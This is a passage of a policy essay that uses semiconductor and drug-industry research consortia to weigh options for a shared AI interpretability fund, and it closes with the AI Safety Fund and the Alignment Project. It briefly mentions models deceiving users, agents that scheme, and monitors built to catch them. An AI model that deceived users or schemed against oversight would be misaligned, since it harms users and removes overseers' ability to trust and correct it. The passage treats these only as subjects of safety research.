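Luc Van den hove, imec's chief executive until 2026, said public funding lets imec start programmes that are too early for industry to finance. Governments also help pay for buildings and equipment. Flanders supplied about a tenth of the more than €1 billion invested in a cleanroom that imec added in 2016. For imec's new pilot line, NanoIC, Flanders and the EU are providing €1.4 billion of €2.5 billion, or 56%. According to *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC*, the project will install more than a hundred tools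 over five years at imec and at partner sites in five other countries. The larger public share could put pressure on imec's neutrality. The president of the European Commission has called imec "essential for our economic security", but many of the companies that use it are American or Asian.

Critics of similar schemes object that taxpayers subsidise research for multinationals with no local operations. Imec responds on its *About us* page by citing an independent study of 2014 to 2023, which credits it with €6.98 billion in added value in Flanders and €3.9 billion in tax revenue. Imec adds the two figures and claims €11.7 for every euro in grants. But people and companies pay much of that tax out of the added value, so the sum counts some money twice. Added value alone comes to about €7.5 per euro of grants, close to the €7 that a separate analysis found in 2020. Both studies concern the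 local economy, and neither shows whether imec's customers do more research than they would without it.

The customers' payments are better evidence that the research is useful to them. By 2013, 587 companies had joined at least one of imec's shared programmes, and industry's payments have grown considerably since. However, Leten and colleagues expected sharing to become harder as chip research moved towards specific applications, because partners would want fewer shared results and more restricted or exclusive ones. The shift towards near-term safety work could also make sharing harder in a joint interpretability laboratory.

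Such a laboratory would also need to offer something its members don't want to buy alone. Frontier developers already own or rent enormous numbers of chips, so a shared computing cluster would attract them much less than a pilot line attracts chipmakers. They might have more use for a neutral place to test their methods against one another's. Imec already does something similar in a programme with 28 partner companies on the environmental footprint of chipmaking. It maintains a common model for calculating emissions, an outside auditor checks the method every year, and anyone can use a public version. To compare white-box tools on frontier models in this way, developers would have to let the laboratory's staff inspect their weights, or run the tests themselves under its supervision.

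## The SNP Consortium and the Structural Genomics Consortium

SRC's members receive licences that outsiders lack, and imec licenses its shared results only to companies that join a programme. Some large drug companies have instead funded research that any competitor could use free of charge, as soon as the funders could. They did so through the SNP Consortium, which began mapping human genetic variation in 1999, and the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), which has published the shapes of human proteins since 2003. The usual explanation, that the companies feared someone else would own the results and charge for them, fits the SNP Consortium well but only partly explains why they funded the SGC.

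### Patents on fragments of genes

In 1991 Craig Venter, a biologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), devised a quick way to label a gene by reading a short sequence of its DNA. The NIH applied for patents on more than 2,700 of these sequences and on the genes they came from, although nobody yet knew what those genes did. It dropped the applications in 1994, but companies had already taken up the method. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) reports that by early 1994 Human Genome Sciences had applied for patents on 9,900 sequences, and that Incyte claimed to have applied for 40,000 more.

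Drug companies worried that they would have to bargain with many owners before they could sell a product. Some made deals with young genomics firms. SmithKline Beecham agreed in 1993 to pay $125 million for exclusive access to Human Genome Sciences' tags, and Hoffmann-La Roche put $70 million into a collaboration with Millennium. In September 1994, Merck instead announced an initial $10 million for researchers at Washington University and elsewhere to produce the same kind of tags and put them in public databases before anyone could claim them. Merck paid for this alone, like the keen firm in the four-firm example, and its competitors got the data for free.

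Researchers then turned to single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places in the genome where one person's DNA has, say, the letter A and another person's has a C. They occur about once in every 1,000 letters, and researchers use them as markers. If people with diabetes have one variant more often than other people do, a gene near that spot may contribute to the disease.

In July 1997 Abbott Laboratories announced that it would invest up to $45 million in Genset, a French company, to build two private SNP databases and patent the SNPs that looked valuable. Two months later Alan Williamson, the Merck vice-president who had designed the company's gene-tag project, led a discussion of this threat at an advisory council on genome research. The council resolved to create a public collection of SNPs, and Francis Collins, who directed the NIH's genome institute, suggested that a consortium of companies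 and public bodies could produce the data.

### A map for $44 million

Ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, launched the SNP Consortium in April 1999. The companies included Pfizer, Novartis, Bayer, AstraZeneca, SmithKline Beecham and Hoffmann-La Roche. Each company promised $3 million over two years, and Wellcome gave $14 million, nearly a third of the $44 million budget. Russo's *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* reports that Wellcome's money helped attract the companies, which would otherwise each have had to spend tens of millions of dollars to collect the data slowly on their own.

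In a summary for the NIH, The SNP Consortium (1999) set a target of identifying 300,000 SNPs by April 2001 and locating at least 150,000 of them on the genome. It had considered waiting for academic researchers to do this, or leaving it to specialised firms and then buying licences.

The consortium owned no laboratory and hired the Whitehead Institute, Washington University and the Sanger Centre to find SNPs, Stanford to map some of them and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory to run the database. The three centres that looked for SNPs started with equal shares of the work and had quarterly targets, which rose from 1,333 SNPs each in the first quarter of production to 17,750 in the last. If a centre fell behind, the consortium could give its work to another or end the contract. Contracting the work out avoided SEMATECH's problem of an underused factory. An interpretability fund could hire outside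 groups in the same way, but it would have trouble writing contracts with such targets for anything except software and benchmarks, because nobody can promise a fixed number of insights each quarter.

Members sat on a board that met every quarter and decided by majority vote, provided that two-thirds of them took part. The scientific and legal committees worked by consensus. A company could withdraw only if the project underperformed. Its contribution was fixed, so it knew from the start the most it could lose.

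By July 2000 the consortium had identified more than 140,000 SNPs and mapped 102,719, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Human Genome Project and SNP Consortium Announce Collaboration* (2000). IBM, Motorola and Amersham Pharmacia Biotech had joined by then. *Openness as infrastructure* reports that the consortium had released 1.4 million SNPs by the end of 2001 and eventually released 1.8 million, six times its target, for a little over $50 million.

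Much of the credit belongs to the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all of human DNA. Mapping one SNP in the laboratory cost about $193, but once the surrounding DNA was in a public database, a computer could find the SNP's position by matching the letters around it. The consortium had planned to map 150,000 SNPs, 114,000 of them this way, and the public sequence arrived faster than expected. In 2000 the two projects also began looking for SNPs together.

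### Patent applications to prevent patents

The consortium wanted nobody, itself included, to own the SNPs. If it had published them unmapped, other companies could have worked out where they belonged and applied for patents. It therefore held each SNP back until it was mapped, then released the mapped SNPs in batches, quarterly at first and later monthly. Members had no access to the data before the public did.

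Holding the data back also created the risk that someone else might find the same SNP in the meantime and claim it. Suppose one of the centres found a SNP in October 1999. The consortium would include it in its next bundle of provisional patent applications, which record a date but lapse after a year unless the applicant files a full application. If a genomics firm found the same SNP in January 2000 and tried to patent it, the consortium could prove that it had found it first. The consortium planned to turn its provisional applications into full ones and then, when it was ready to release the SNPs, into statutory invention registrations. The US patent office used these to put an invention on public record without giving anyone the right to exclude other users.

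Patent law also moved in the companies' favour. In 1998 the patent office granted Incyte a patent on gene tags, and the office's director of biotechnology examination defended the decision in the journal *Science*. Scientists objected, as did Williamson, who cited Merck's project as evidence that drug companies regarded such research tools as "pre-competitive". New guidelines in 2001 required applicants to show a "substantial" use for a sequence, and in 2005 a federal court refused Monsanto a patent on tags from maize because nobody knew what the genes did. By that year, Sturdy writes, even the most confident commercial competitors had conceded that they might as well put their own SNPs in the public domain.

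### Protein structures that nobody may patent

Genes carry the instructions for proteins, and most drugs work by attaching to a protein. A chemist who knows a protein's three-dimensional shape can design a molecule to fit it. According to the Structural Genomics Consortium's (SGC) account of its origins, drug companies and Wellcome joined forces in 2000 to determine these shapes. They brought in Williamson, by then a former Merck executive, to help write the business plan. But when the SGC started work, its founding members were Wellcome, three Canadian public funders and only one drug company, GlaxoSmithKline.

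The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) is a British charity with its head office in Toronto, and its scientists work in university laboratories in several countries. *About SGC* describes a "never-patent" rule, under which these scientists must make all their data, materials and tools public without restrictions on use, including those they develop with companies. *SGC Open Science Policy* extends this rule to all research by scientists with an SGC appointment, even projects that neither the SGC nor its members pay for, so they can't publish minor results through the SGC and patent the best ones elsewhere.

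A member pays about €5 million for a five-year phase and gets a seat on the board, which has an independent chair, and the right to nominate proteins whose structures it wants. According to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *FAQ for Non-Scientists*, nine drug companies were partners in the phase from 2020 to 2025, including Bayer, Pfizer, Takeda and both companies named Merck. Their dues would come to about €9 million a year, or €45,000 for each of the SGC's roughly 200 scientists and support staff at the time. That can't have covered salaries and laboratories, so much of the work depended on grants from governments and charities.

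Nominating a protein can reveal a company's plans, so members nominate their targets in confidence and the SGC works from a combined list. Competitors who find a new structure in the public database can tell that someone was interested in the protein, but not who. Perkmann and Schildt (2014), in *Open data partnerships between firms and universities*, call this "mediated revealing". They also found that the SGC made the companies' questions more attractive to academics by letting the academics also pursue their own goals.

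The first phase aimed for more than 350 human protein structures and produced 392. The next aimed for 650 and produced 665. A structure counted only if the protein was on the agreed list, and a committee of independent academics judged whether the work was good enough. These rules protected the funders against a laboratory meeting its target with easy proteins.

The SGC later turned to chemical probes, small molecules that each act on one protein and leave most others alone. A biologist can use one to block that protein in a cell and watch what changes. These probes are unrelated to the ones researchers train on AI models. Many of the SGC's probes came from joint projects with company chemists, whose employers had to agree beforehand to give the finished molecule away.

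### The SGC in 2026

The Structural Genomics Consortium (2026) counts more than 4,000 published protein structures and more than 200 chemical probes, plus over 140 probes that companies and academics have donated. It now coordinates Target 2035, an attempt to find molecules that act on almost all human proteins by 2035. Funders of this work include the NIH, the Gates Foundation and the Michael J. Fox Foundation.

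In January 2026 Pfizer and the SGC began leading LIGAND-AI, a project with 18 partners, including AstraZeneca, Novo Nordisk and IBM. Its budget is more than €60 million over five years, according to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *IHI Project LIGAND-AI Launches to Advance Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Driven Drug Discovery* (2026). That is well above the roughly €45 million that nine companies would pay in dues over the same period. The project's funding comes through the Innovative Health Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and industry. The partners will measure which molecules bind to which proteins, publish billions of data points and use them to train AI models that predict new matches.

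The Acceleration Consortium's *Global research consortia join forces to accelerate AI-driven drug discovery* (2026) announces a partnership that gives the SGC access to expertise in automated laboratories. In November 2026, a new site at Leicester joined the SGC. Scientists there will test in cells whether AI-designed molecules attach to the right protein.

In one of the SGC's newer programmes, a laboratory can send in a purified protein, which the SGC tests against large collections of molecules. Everyone gets the data, and the laboratory also gets confirmed hits, which are molecules shown to bind to its protein. A joint interpretability fund could offer developers a similar exchange by giving a company that supplied a model for study a detailed analysis of it and making the methods public.

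### What happened to Celera's genes

The founders of both consortia assumed that researchers do more with open data than with proprietary data. The best test of this is Celera, which Venter led from 1998 in a race against the public project to sequence the human genome. Celera published a draft in 2001. Academics could use it freely for non-commercial research, but companies had to negotiate a licence for any commercial product. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, even though everyone knew that the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003 and end Celera's control over them.

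*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010; final version 2013) tracked 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced first. By 2009, there were on average 1.2 scientific publications per gene linking it to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

That comparison could mislead because the public project had first targeted genes that doctors already cared about, which left Celera with less promising ones. Williams addressed this in two further ways, one of which was to follow the same gene over time. While Celera controlled a gene, researchers published about 0.11 fewer papers on it per year, a large drop given that most genes attract almost none. The chance that anyone had linked the gene to a trait, even tentatively, was 8.3 percentage points lower.

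The other comparison covered only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003. The amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict the year it was sequenced, so which genes spent the extra year under Celera's control was nearly random. The two groups soon had similar numbers of publications each year, but the genes released in 2003 still lagged in known links to traits years later. Researchers seem to have lost about a year of work on those genes and never made it up.

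Across all the methods, Williams puts the loss at 20% to 30% of later research and product development. If Celera's genes had done as well as the others, there would have been about 1,400 more publications and 40 more diagnostic tests by 2009, though this estimate rests on the simple comparison and is probably too high. Williams cites a study by Fiona Murray and colleagues that found an effect of similar size. Citations to papers on genetically engineered mice rose by 20% to 40% after DuPont's restrictions on the mice ended.

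The effect is strikingly large given that Celera's terms were fairly mild and lasted two years at most. An interpretability fund might well choose similar terms to recover some of its costs, making its tools free for academics but requiring a licence for commercial use. Celera's example suggests that the fund would lose a good deal of follow-up work as a result. But Williams measured only what people did with the data once it existed. The whole genome may have been sequenced sooner because Celera competed to sequence it, and the company did so partly because it hoped to own some of the genome. A fund can avoid this trade-off because it pays for the research beforehand and doesn't need to sell the results.

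### Evaluations of the SGC

Nobody has tested the SGC's effect in a comparable way. The fullest assessment is RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium*, from 2014, which drew largely on interviews. Funders told the evaluators that the SGC's results were reliable and easy to reproduce, that it worked quickly, and that it let them explore new areas of science at lower risk. The evaluators judged the SGC a viable model. But the SGC commissioned the study, and people who keep funding an organisation are likely to think well of it.

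de Vrueh and Crommelin (2017), in *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*, point to a deeper difficulty, which the evaluators themselves had raised. A new drug depends on the work of many groups over many years, so it is hard to say what any one of them caused. The same caution applies to the claim in UIDP's *Open Science in Cross-Sector Partnerships* (2023) that more than $400 million in early research projects "can be tied" to the SGC. Some of those projects would have gone ahead without it.

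When the SGC began, companies objected that their own structural biologists could solve any of these problems without help. Aled Edwards, the SGC's chief executive, conceded in 2014 to the journal SciBX that this was true. If so, the SGC's main contribution has been to keep companies from repeating each other's work, and to give everyone else results that would otherwise have stayed inside a company. *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way*, which argues for the SGC's approach, adds that the SGC has sent out tens of thousands of samples with hardly any paperwork, because there are no rights to negotiate.

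### Fear of an owner

Sturdy concludes that the companies put genetic data in the public domain mainly to keep young genomics firms from gaining power over them, and that public spirit had little to do with it. This is an inference from published documents and interviews, and the SNP Consortium also gave the NIH other reasons, such as shared costs and the poor quality and timing of existing projects. But the companies' other dealings support Sturdy's reading. Bristol-Myers Squibb was reportedly preparing a private SNP collection with two partners in 1997, two years before it helped to found the SNP Consortium. Novartis, another founder, later bought access to Celera's data. These companies did not object to private data when they could control it or get it early, and the public map protected them if they couldn't.

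The drug companies gave up little by sharing this protection with competitors. If every drug company avoids the same licence fee, none gains an advantage over the others, and they can still compete with the drugs they develop from the map. The genomics firms bore the loss because they had less to sell.

Fear that someone would own the map explains why the companies wanted a public one, but not why each of them helped pay for it. Suppose that without the public map, each of the ten would have had to buy private data for two years at $5 million a year, the lowest price that drug companies paid Celera. Together they would have spent $100 million, compared with the $30 million they contributed to the public map. But a company that refused to join would have kept its $3 million and still had the map if the others went ahead. Joining was in its own financial interest only if refusing would have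 raised the chance of the whole project failing by at least 30 percentage points, or 10 points at Celera's highest price. One refusal would have removed just 7% of the budget, so it seems unlikely to have raised the chance of failure by even 10 points, unless other companies would have followed.

The low price and the ban on withdrawal must have made it easier to join. Wellcome's grant probably mattered too, because a large early grant can make the remaining contributions worth paying when a project has to reach a minimum size. A map with too few markers is nearly useless for searching the whole genome, and the consortium's scientists estimated that such a search would need between 60,000 and 600,000 SNPs. In the four-firm example, where every extra dollar of research was useful, a moderate grant merely replaced what the firms would have given. The consortium's companies also paid fixed amounts,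 so they could not give less because Wellcome had given more.

The SGC is harder to explain as a defence against gene patents. It began work after the patent office tightened its rules, and more drug companies joined as the threat receded. Edwards told SciBX that companies had at first complained that any donation to the public good would help their competitors, and admitted there was some truth in this. Nine of them were nevertheless funding it by the early 2020s.

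### Paying to choose the targets

A sceptic could say that the SGC's members are buying influence. They can't keep the results to themselves, but they help decide what the SGC researches. A company that has asked for a protein's structure can have its chemists ready when the structure is published, while competitors may not even notice it. The SGC invites new partners to "influence and govern" its direction. Departures also support this view. GlaxoSmithKline, the only founding drug company, and Eli Lilly both eventually left but can still use everything the SGC publishes, so the companies that stay must be paying for something those two gave up.

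This objection barely applies to the SNP Consortium, whose members paid for an evenly spaced map of the whole genome, which left few choices to influence. It is largely correct about the SGC, but the right to choose some of the structures is also a club good that the consortium uses to limit free riding. Because members get this right, the SGC can reward them while keeping the structures themselves a public good, whereas SEMATECH relied on an equipment holdback. The drawback is that proteins of interest to drug companies get more attention than others, although public and charitable members also vote on the board, and the SGC has concentrated on proteins that few people had studied.

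Frontier developers might pay for the same right, whether or not they have an upstream owner to fear. A company that discovers its newest model deceiving users in an unexpected way may not want to announce it, but would probably like outside researchers to work on the problem. It could nominate the topic to a joint fund in confidence, the fund could study it in open models, and everyone could use the resulting methods. Keeping the secret would be harder than it is for drug companies, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. If one of their models has just behaved strangely in public, the others will easily guess which company nominated the topic.

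## The Accelerating Medicines Partnership and the Innovative Medicines Initiative

The Wellcome Trust paid nearly a third of the SNP Consortium's costs, and governments have paid larger shares of two other partnerships between drug companies. The US Accelerating Medicines Partnership (AMP) began in 2014. Europe's Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) began in 2008 and continues as the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI). Companies contribute to AMP partly in kind, with staff time, data and materials instead of cash, and to the European programmes almost entirely in kind. These in-kind contributions make it hard to tell how much research the public money has added.

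### The NIH, its foundation and ten companies

More than 95% of attempts to develop a new drug fail. In later trials the most common reason is that the drug doesn't work, sometimes because its designers chose the wrong target, the gene or protein it acts on. AMP gathers evidence about which targets matter in a disease, and companies then compete to design drugs for them. The NIH, the US drug regulator and ten companies, including Pfizer, Merck and GlaxoSmithKline, launched it with several nonprofits. The NIH gives these five-year commitments for the first three projects, in millions of dollars:

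| Disease area | NIH | Companies, cash | Companies, in kind | Nonprofits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 69.6 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 132.5 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 31.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 59.3 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis and lupus | 20.9 | 20.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 41.9 |
| **Total** | **121.5** | **64.1** | **46.5** | **1.6** | **233.7** |

The companies provided 34% of AMP's cash, but 47% of its total funding once their in-kind contributions are included. In the Alzheimer's project, they provided 24% of the cash and 47% of the total. Whether AMP looks like an equal partnership therefore depends on how much the companies' staff time and materials were worth.

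The partners fund research through two separate routes, according to Gerberding (2024), who runs the NIH's foundation, a separate nonprofit. The foundation collects the companies' money and awards it as grants and contracts, and the companies sit on the project team that oversees the science. The NIH spends its own share through its normal grant system and supervises that research itself, and the companies' role in it varies by project. Each project also has a steering committee of its partners, which answers to an executive committee made up of the NIH, the regulator, company leaders and nonprofits.

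Setting up a project normally takes 18 months: six to design the concept, five to recruit partners and seven to write the research plan. The foundation accepts only precompetitive projects that no organisation could do as well alone and that nobody else is already doing.

All partners have agreed to make AMP's data and analyses public, though researchers have to register to use the Parkinson's data. As in the SGC, outsiders can use the results for free, but only members help decide what the project studies.

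By October 2024 AMP had grown to ten projects, 34 companies and $834 million, including contributions in kind. One of the newer projects, on the nerve disease ALS, has started a data portal that should become the largest source of data for ALS research, according to BioSpace's *Dan Doctoroff, Biogen and NIAMS honored for advancing biomedical research*. Verily, a health technology company and AMP partner, has a two-year, $9.2 million NIH award to help researchers find and analyse data across projects. This growth suggests that companies find AMP useful, but they have never had to fund it without the NIH.

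### Stopping at a milestone

Under milestone-based funding, a funder releases money in stages and can stop if a project misses an agreed target, as the SNP Consortium could. AMP's steering committees also review milestones regularly, but the NIH describes no automatic cut-off, so the partners seem to decide for themselves whether to end a project early.

If each project costs $10 million a year for five years, and a review after two years can identify the 40% that will fail, stopping those projects saves $30 million each and lowers the average cost per project from $50 million to $38 million. Companies may also join more readily if they know they can stop paying for a project that isn't working.

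The saving depends on choosing a milestone that measures whether the research is useful. A fund that had tied its payments to the standard scores for sparse autoencoders would have kept paying as Google DeepMind's team improved those scores, without learning whether the method was useful. The share of hidden motivations that an auditor finds with a new tool would be a better milestone, although it would suit slow, basic research less well.

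### How Europe matches company contributions

IMI was a partnership between the European Commission and EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association. IHI has added associations for medical devices, imaging and biotechnology. The EU's cash pays for universities, research institutes, small companies, patient groups and regulators to take part. EFPIA's companies receive none of it. *The Innovative Medicines Initiative*, a review of the first ten years, explains that the companies usually contribute their researchers' time, reagents and equipment.

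Most of IMI's calls for proposals in its second phase had two stages. If six companies wanted a better blood test for Alzheimer's disease, for example, they would first agree on the topic and on what each would contribute. Groups of universities and small firms would then compete to work with them, and the winning group would write the full proposal with the companies. The average project in this phase had about 25 participants, including six EFPIA companies.

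The Commission and industry each hold half of the votes on IHI's board. A decision needs 75%, so industry can't pass one without the Commission, and the Commission needs at least half of industry's votes.

The European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025) shows what each side had contributed by the end of 2024, in millions of euros:

| Programme | EU cash | Partners' cash | Partners' contributions in kind |
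|---|---|---|---|
| IMI, first phase (from 2008) | 938 | 22 | 837 |
| IMI, second phase (from 2014) | 1,212 | 41 | 1,387 |
| IHI (from 2021) | 167 | 4 | 59 |

The partners here are the companies and a smaller number of charities and other organisations. Less than 3% of what they gave to IMI was cash. About €200 million of the in-kind contributions in the table had not yet been validated.

### What a contribution in kind is worth

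Staff time is difficult to value even when everyone is honest. The auditors checked four payments connected with IMI and IHI in 2024 and found one error, caused partly by miscalculated hourly rates. But even a correct figure shows only what a contribution cost, not whether the company would have spent the money anyway.

Suppose the EU gives a project €10 million and the companies report contributions of €10 million. Two-thirds of the staff time comes from researchers who would have worked on the same problem in their own laboratories. The companies value their existing compounds and data at €3 million but spend only €0.5 million preparing and sharing them.

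| Contribution | Reported value | New spending |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | €6m | €2m |
| Compounds and data | €3m | €0.5m |
| Cash | €1m | €1m |
| **Total** | **€10m** | **€3.5m** |

The companies add only 35 cents for each euro of public money, although they appear to match the EU euro for euro. If the EU's grant also covers university research that the companies would otherwise have commissioned for €2 million, their net addition falls from €3.5 million to €1.5 million. The EU counts costs that companies incur in carrying out a project. This rule should limit the overpricing of things they already own, but it doesn't exclude the cost of staff who would have done the same work anyway.

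The EU also lets companies count "additional activities", which are outside the programme's budget but support its aims. The auditors do not audit these activities, and they warn that they may be less effective because not all of them have to win a competition for funding. In an EU hydrogen partnership with similar rules, companies had to contribute €380 million and reported about €1,185 million, 88% of it for additional activities. IHI limits additional activities to 40% of contributions in kind. The auditors view IHI more favourably because its partners contribute mainly to projects that have won a competition.

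A contribution can also be worth more than it costs the contributor. A failed drug compound may be almost worthless to its owner but very useful to a university that could not make it. White-box access to a frontier model is an even clearer example, since granting it may cost a developer little. Under a formula that matched only costs, the developer would get almost no credit for that access, even if a joint interpretability fund badly needed it.

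Pricing chips is a more ordinary problem. If a developer lent a fund 1,000 chips for a year, the loan would be worth $13 million at $1.50 an hour and $26 million at $3 an hour, the two rental prices used earlier. A public funder that matched it dollar for dollar could owe twice as much for the same chips, depending on the price used. The fund could avoid this by setting one price in advance, or by recording chip-hours and access separately from cash.

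### The universities' complaint

IMI's intellectual property rules differed from the EU's usual research rules, and universities objected to them from the start. In July 2010 the European University Association and its partners called the rules complex and potentially unbalanced, in a statement quoted in ScienceGuide's *Medicijninnovatie onder druk* (2010). They said that many universities, research institutes and small firms had held back because of the rules and an "unattractive funding model", leaving participation in the first two calls "well below potential".

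LERU (2010), a group of leading research universities, supported IMI's scientific aims and endorsed the statement's principles. But it called IMI an example of "how a private–public partnership should not be set up", according to Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *Innovative Medicines Initiative unfair to academia* (2010). Pharmafile's *Universities attack European research grant* (2010) reports that LERU's biggest complaint was about funding and reimbursement. This problem is predictable when companies contribute in kind, for example with staff time, because the university receives no money from them and has to cover any cost that the public grant leaves out.

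IMI responded that November with its *Guidance Note for IMI Applicants and Participants* (2010), which emphasised the flexibility that the rules already allowed. LERU (2013) was still asking IMI to bring its financial and contractual rules into line with the EU's next research programme, and in 2017 an official evaluation recommended a more flexible policy on intellectual property. American universities have similar concerns; MIT, for example, has warned its faculty about SRC's terms. An interpretability fund that needs academics would benefit from negotiating with them before its first call for proposals, because both they and the companies must agree to the terms.

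### A data network and an antibiotic

The IMI project EHDEN addressed a problem many drug companies share. Hospitals store patient records in different formats, so a researcher comparing treatments across countries must first translate each set of records. EHDEN used public grants and company contributions to build a network in which the records follow a common data model, so researchers can analyse them in the same way. Other IMI projects, including OPTIMA, PIONEER and HARMONY, later used the network in their own research. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) reports that the data model has become a standard, and EHDEN's partners set up a nonprofit body to continue the work. Like SEMATECH's cost model, the data model becomes more valuable as more competitors adopt it.

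IMI also contributed to a finished drug. From 2015, its COMBACTE-CARE project supported two clinical studies of Emblaveo, a combination of drugs for infections that resist other antibiotics. The Commission approved it in April 2024. Doctors keep such antibiotics in reserve, which limits sales, so companies would quite plausibly have done less of this research without public money.

The official evaluations are mostly positive. By the Commission's count, the second phase of IMI produced 439 research tools, drug candidates and other assets against a target of 50, though this margin may reflect a low target more than the research itself. It also completed 24 regulatory procedures, twice its target, but missed its goals for involving small companies and patient groups. The European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI)* (2024) drew on interviews with 20 people,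 all of whom helped to run or advise the programme or took part in its projects.

### What the public money bought

The Commission measures the effect of its money with a "leverage factor", the partners' contributions divided by the EU's. For the second phase of IMI, the 2024 evaluation calculated (2,955 − 1,452) / 1,452 = 1.035, with costs in millions of euros. The 2025 evaluation raised this to 1.06 and called it "a strong case for the value of public funding". But the rules require the partners to match the EU's money, so the factor would be close to 1 even if the companies had planned to do all of their share anyway. Both evaluations acknowledge that the rules determine the factor, but neither estimates what the companies would have spent without IMI. Research Professional News' *EU medicines initiative assessed* (2016) reports that an evaluation of nine completed projects found €1.64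 of industry money per EU euro, a figure with the same problem.

Some of the money may have paid for research the companies already wanted. The companies drafted the topics for most calls in IMI's second phase. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argues in *More private than public* (2020) that industry dominated the agenda and that IMI's scientific committee did little to correct this. Some of the public money might also have gone to similar research anyway, since the NIH's money for AMP came from the institutes that already funded research on the same diseases, and the EU's money for IMI came from its general research programme. Theory suggests that matching encourages extra spending only when the match is new money.

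But companies can want a result without being willing to pay for it alone. IMI launched a programme of more than €300 million on Ebola after the 2014 outbreak in west Africa, where few patients could have paid for a vaccine. IHI's slow start also suggests that contributions in kind are not just relabelled existing work. Its participants must cover at least 45% of project costs, and by the end of 2024 the programme had reached only 10% of its contribution target. If companies could easily relabel existing work, they should have had little trouble contributing enough. This evidence is weak, though, because IHI also blamed new EU rules and the UK's temporary exclusion from funding. Recruitment has since improved. EFPIA's *Innovative Health Initiative* reports that one recent call selected 13 projects. Another IHI project, PROBE, will receive €14 million from the EU, €13.2 million from industry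 and €4.3 million from other partners.

Matched funding probably led to some research that companies would not otherwise have done, especially on antibiotics and epidemics, and to a good deal of coordination between companies and universities. The companies almost certainly added less than their contributions suggest. Unlike SEMATECH, neither AMP nor IMI has had to survive without its subsidy.

A government that matched developers' spending on interpretability could reduce the problem by counting only what each developer spent above its average for the previous three years. It would first need to see developers' interpretability budgets, which they don't publish.

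## Pooled funds for AI safety research

Rival AI developers have paid into two shared research funds, the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. Both are far smaller than SEMATECH or IMI, and both cover AI safety in general, so interpretability projects must compete with other safety research for the money. Neither fund commits the developers to pay again.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. That October, they announced the AI Safety Fund for independent researchers in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The fund started with just over $10 million from the four companies, the McGovern and Packard foundations, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The donors don't appear to have published how much each gave,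 so the industry's share is unknown.

The fund's main purpose was to improve evaluations, which test what a model can do, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The companies had recently promised the White House to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their models, and the Forum described the fund as an important part of keeping that promise. The promise probably helps explain why the fund favoured testing models over studying how they work.

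The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the fund with advice from a committee that included experts from AI companies. For the first round, in April 2024, it invited researchers to apply instead of holding an open competition. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limits these grants to new methods for evaluating models, including red teaming and benchmarks. The fund would also pay only for research on deployed versions of state-of-the-art models. That rule was a serious obstacle to interpretability research, because outsiders don't have white-box access to most such models. A team studying an advanced open model might still have qualified.

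An open competition followed in late 2024. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call Meridian Institute AI Safety Fund awards* (2024) advertised calls on biosecurity and cybersecurity to the university's researchers, and the fund also invited proposals on AI agents and synthetic content. Applications closed in January 2025. In June, Meridian announced that it was shutting down, and the Forum began running the fund itself.

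The Frontier Model Forum named the winners in December 2025, 11 months after applications closed. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. Judging by their titles, none of the 11 is an interpretability project. For example, the California Institute of Technology is working on detecting dangerous proteins, and the University of Illinois is studying the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer.

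The project closest to interpretability is probably Apollo Research's, which is building monitors to catch agents that scheme, or secretly pursue their own goals. But these monitors are "black box", meaning they don't use the model's activations. A project's title may not list all its methods, and FAR.AI's study of attacks on language models could involve looking inside open ones. Even so, the fund seems to have spent little or nothing on interpretability itself.

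Excluding the second round's grants, the fund had roughly $5 million for the first round, running costs and any later grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* reserves the remaining money for narrowly scoped projects on "urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security. A benchmark for comparing white-box monitors could qualify, but slow work towards a full account of how neural networks work would not.

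### The Alignment Project

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, including when nobody is checking. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project to fund such research around the world. It began with £15 million, and its first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and several British and Canadian public bodies. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, by which time the total had reached £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

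OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's contribution at $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon don't appear to have published theirs. Part of the support is computing time from Amazon and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Google is not a backer, although one of its DeepMind researchers advises the project.

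The sum is large for this field. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the main charitable funder (since renamed Coefficient Giving), had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. But £27 million is less than half the £59 million budget of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA.

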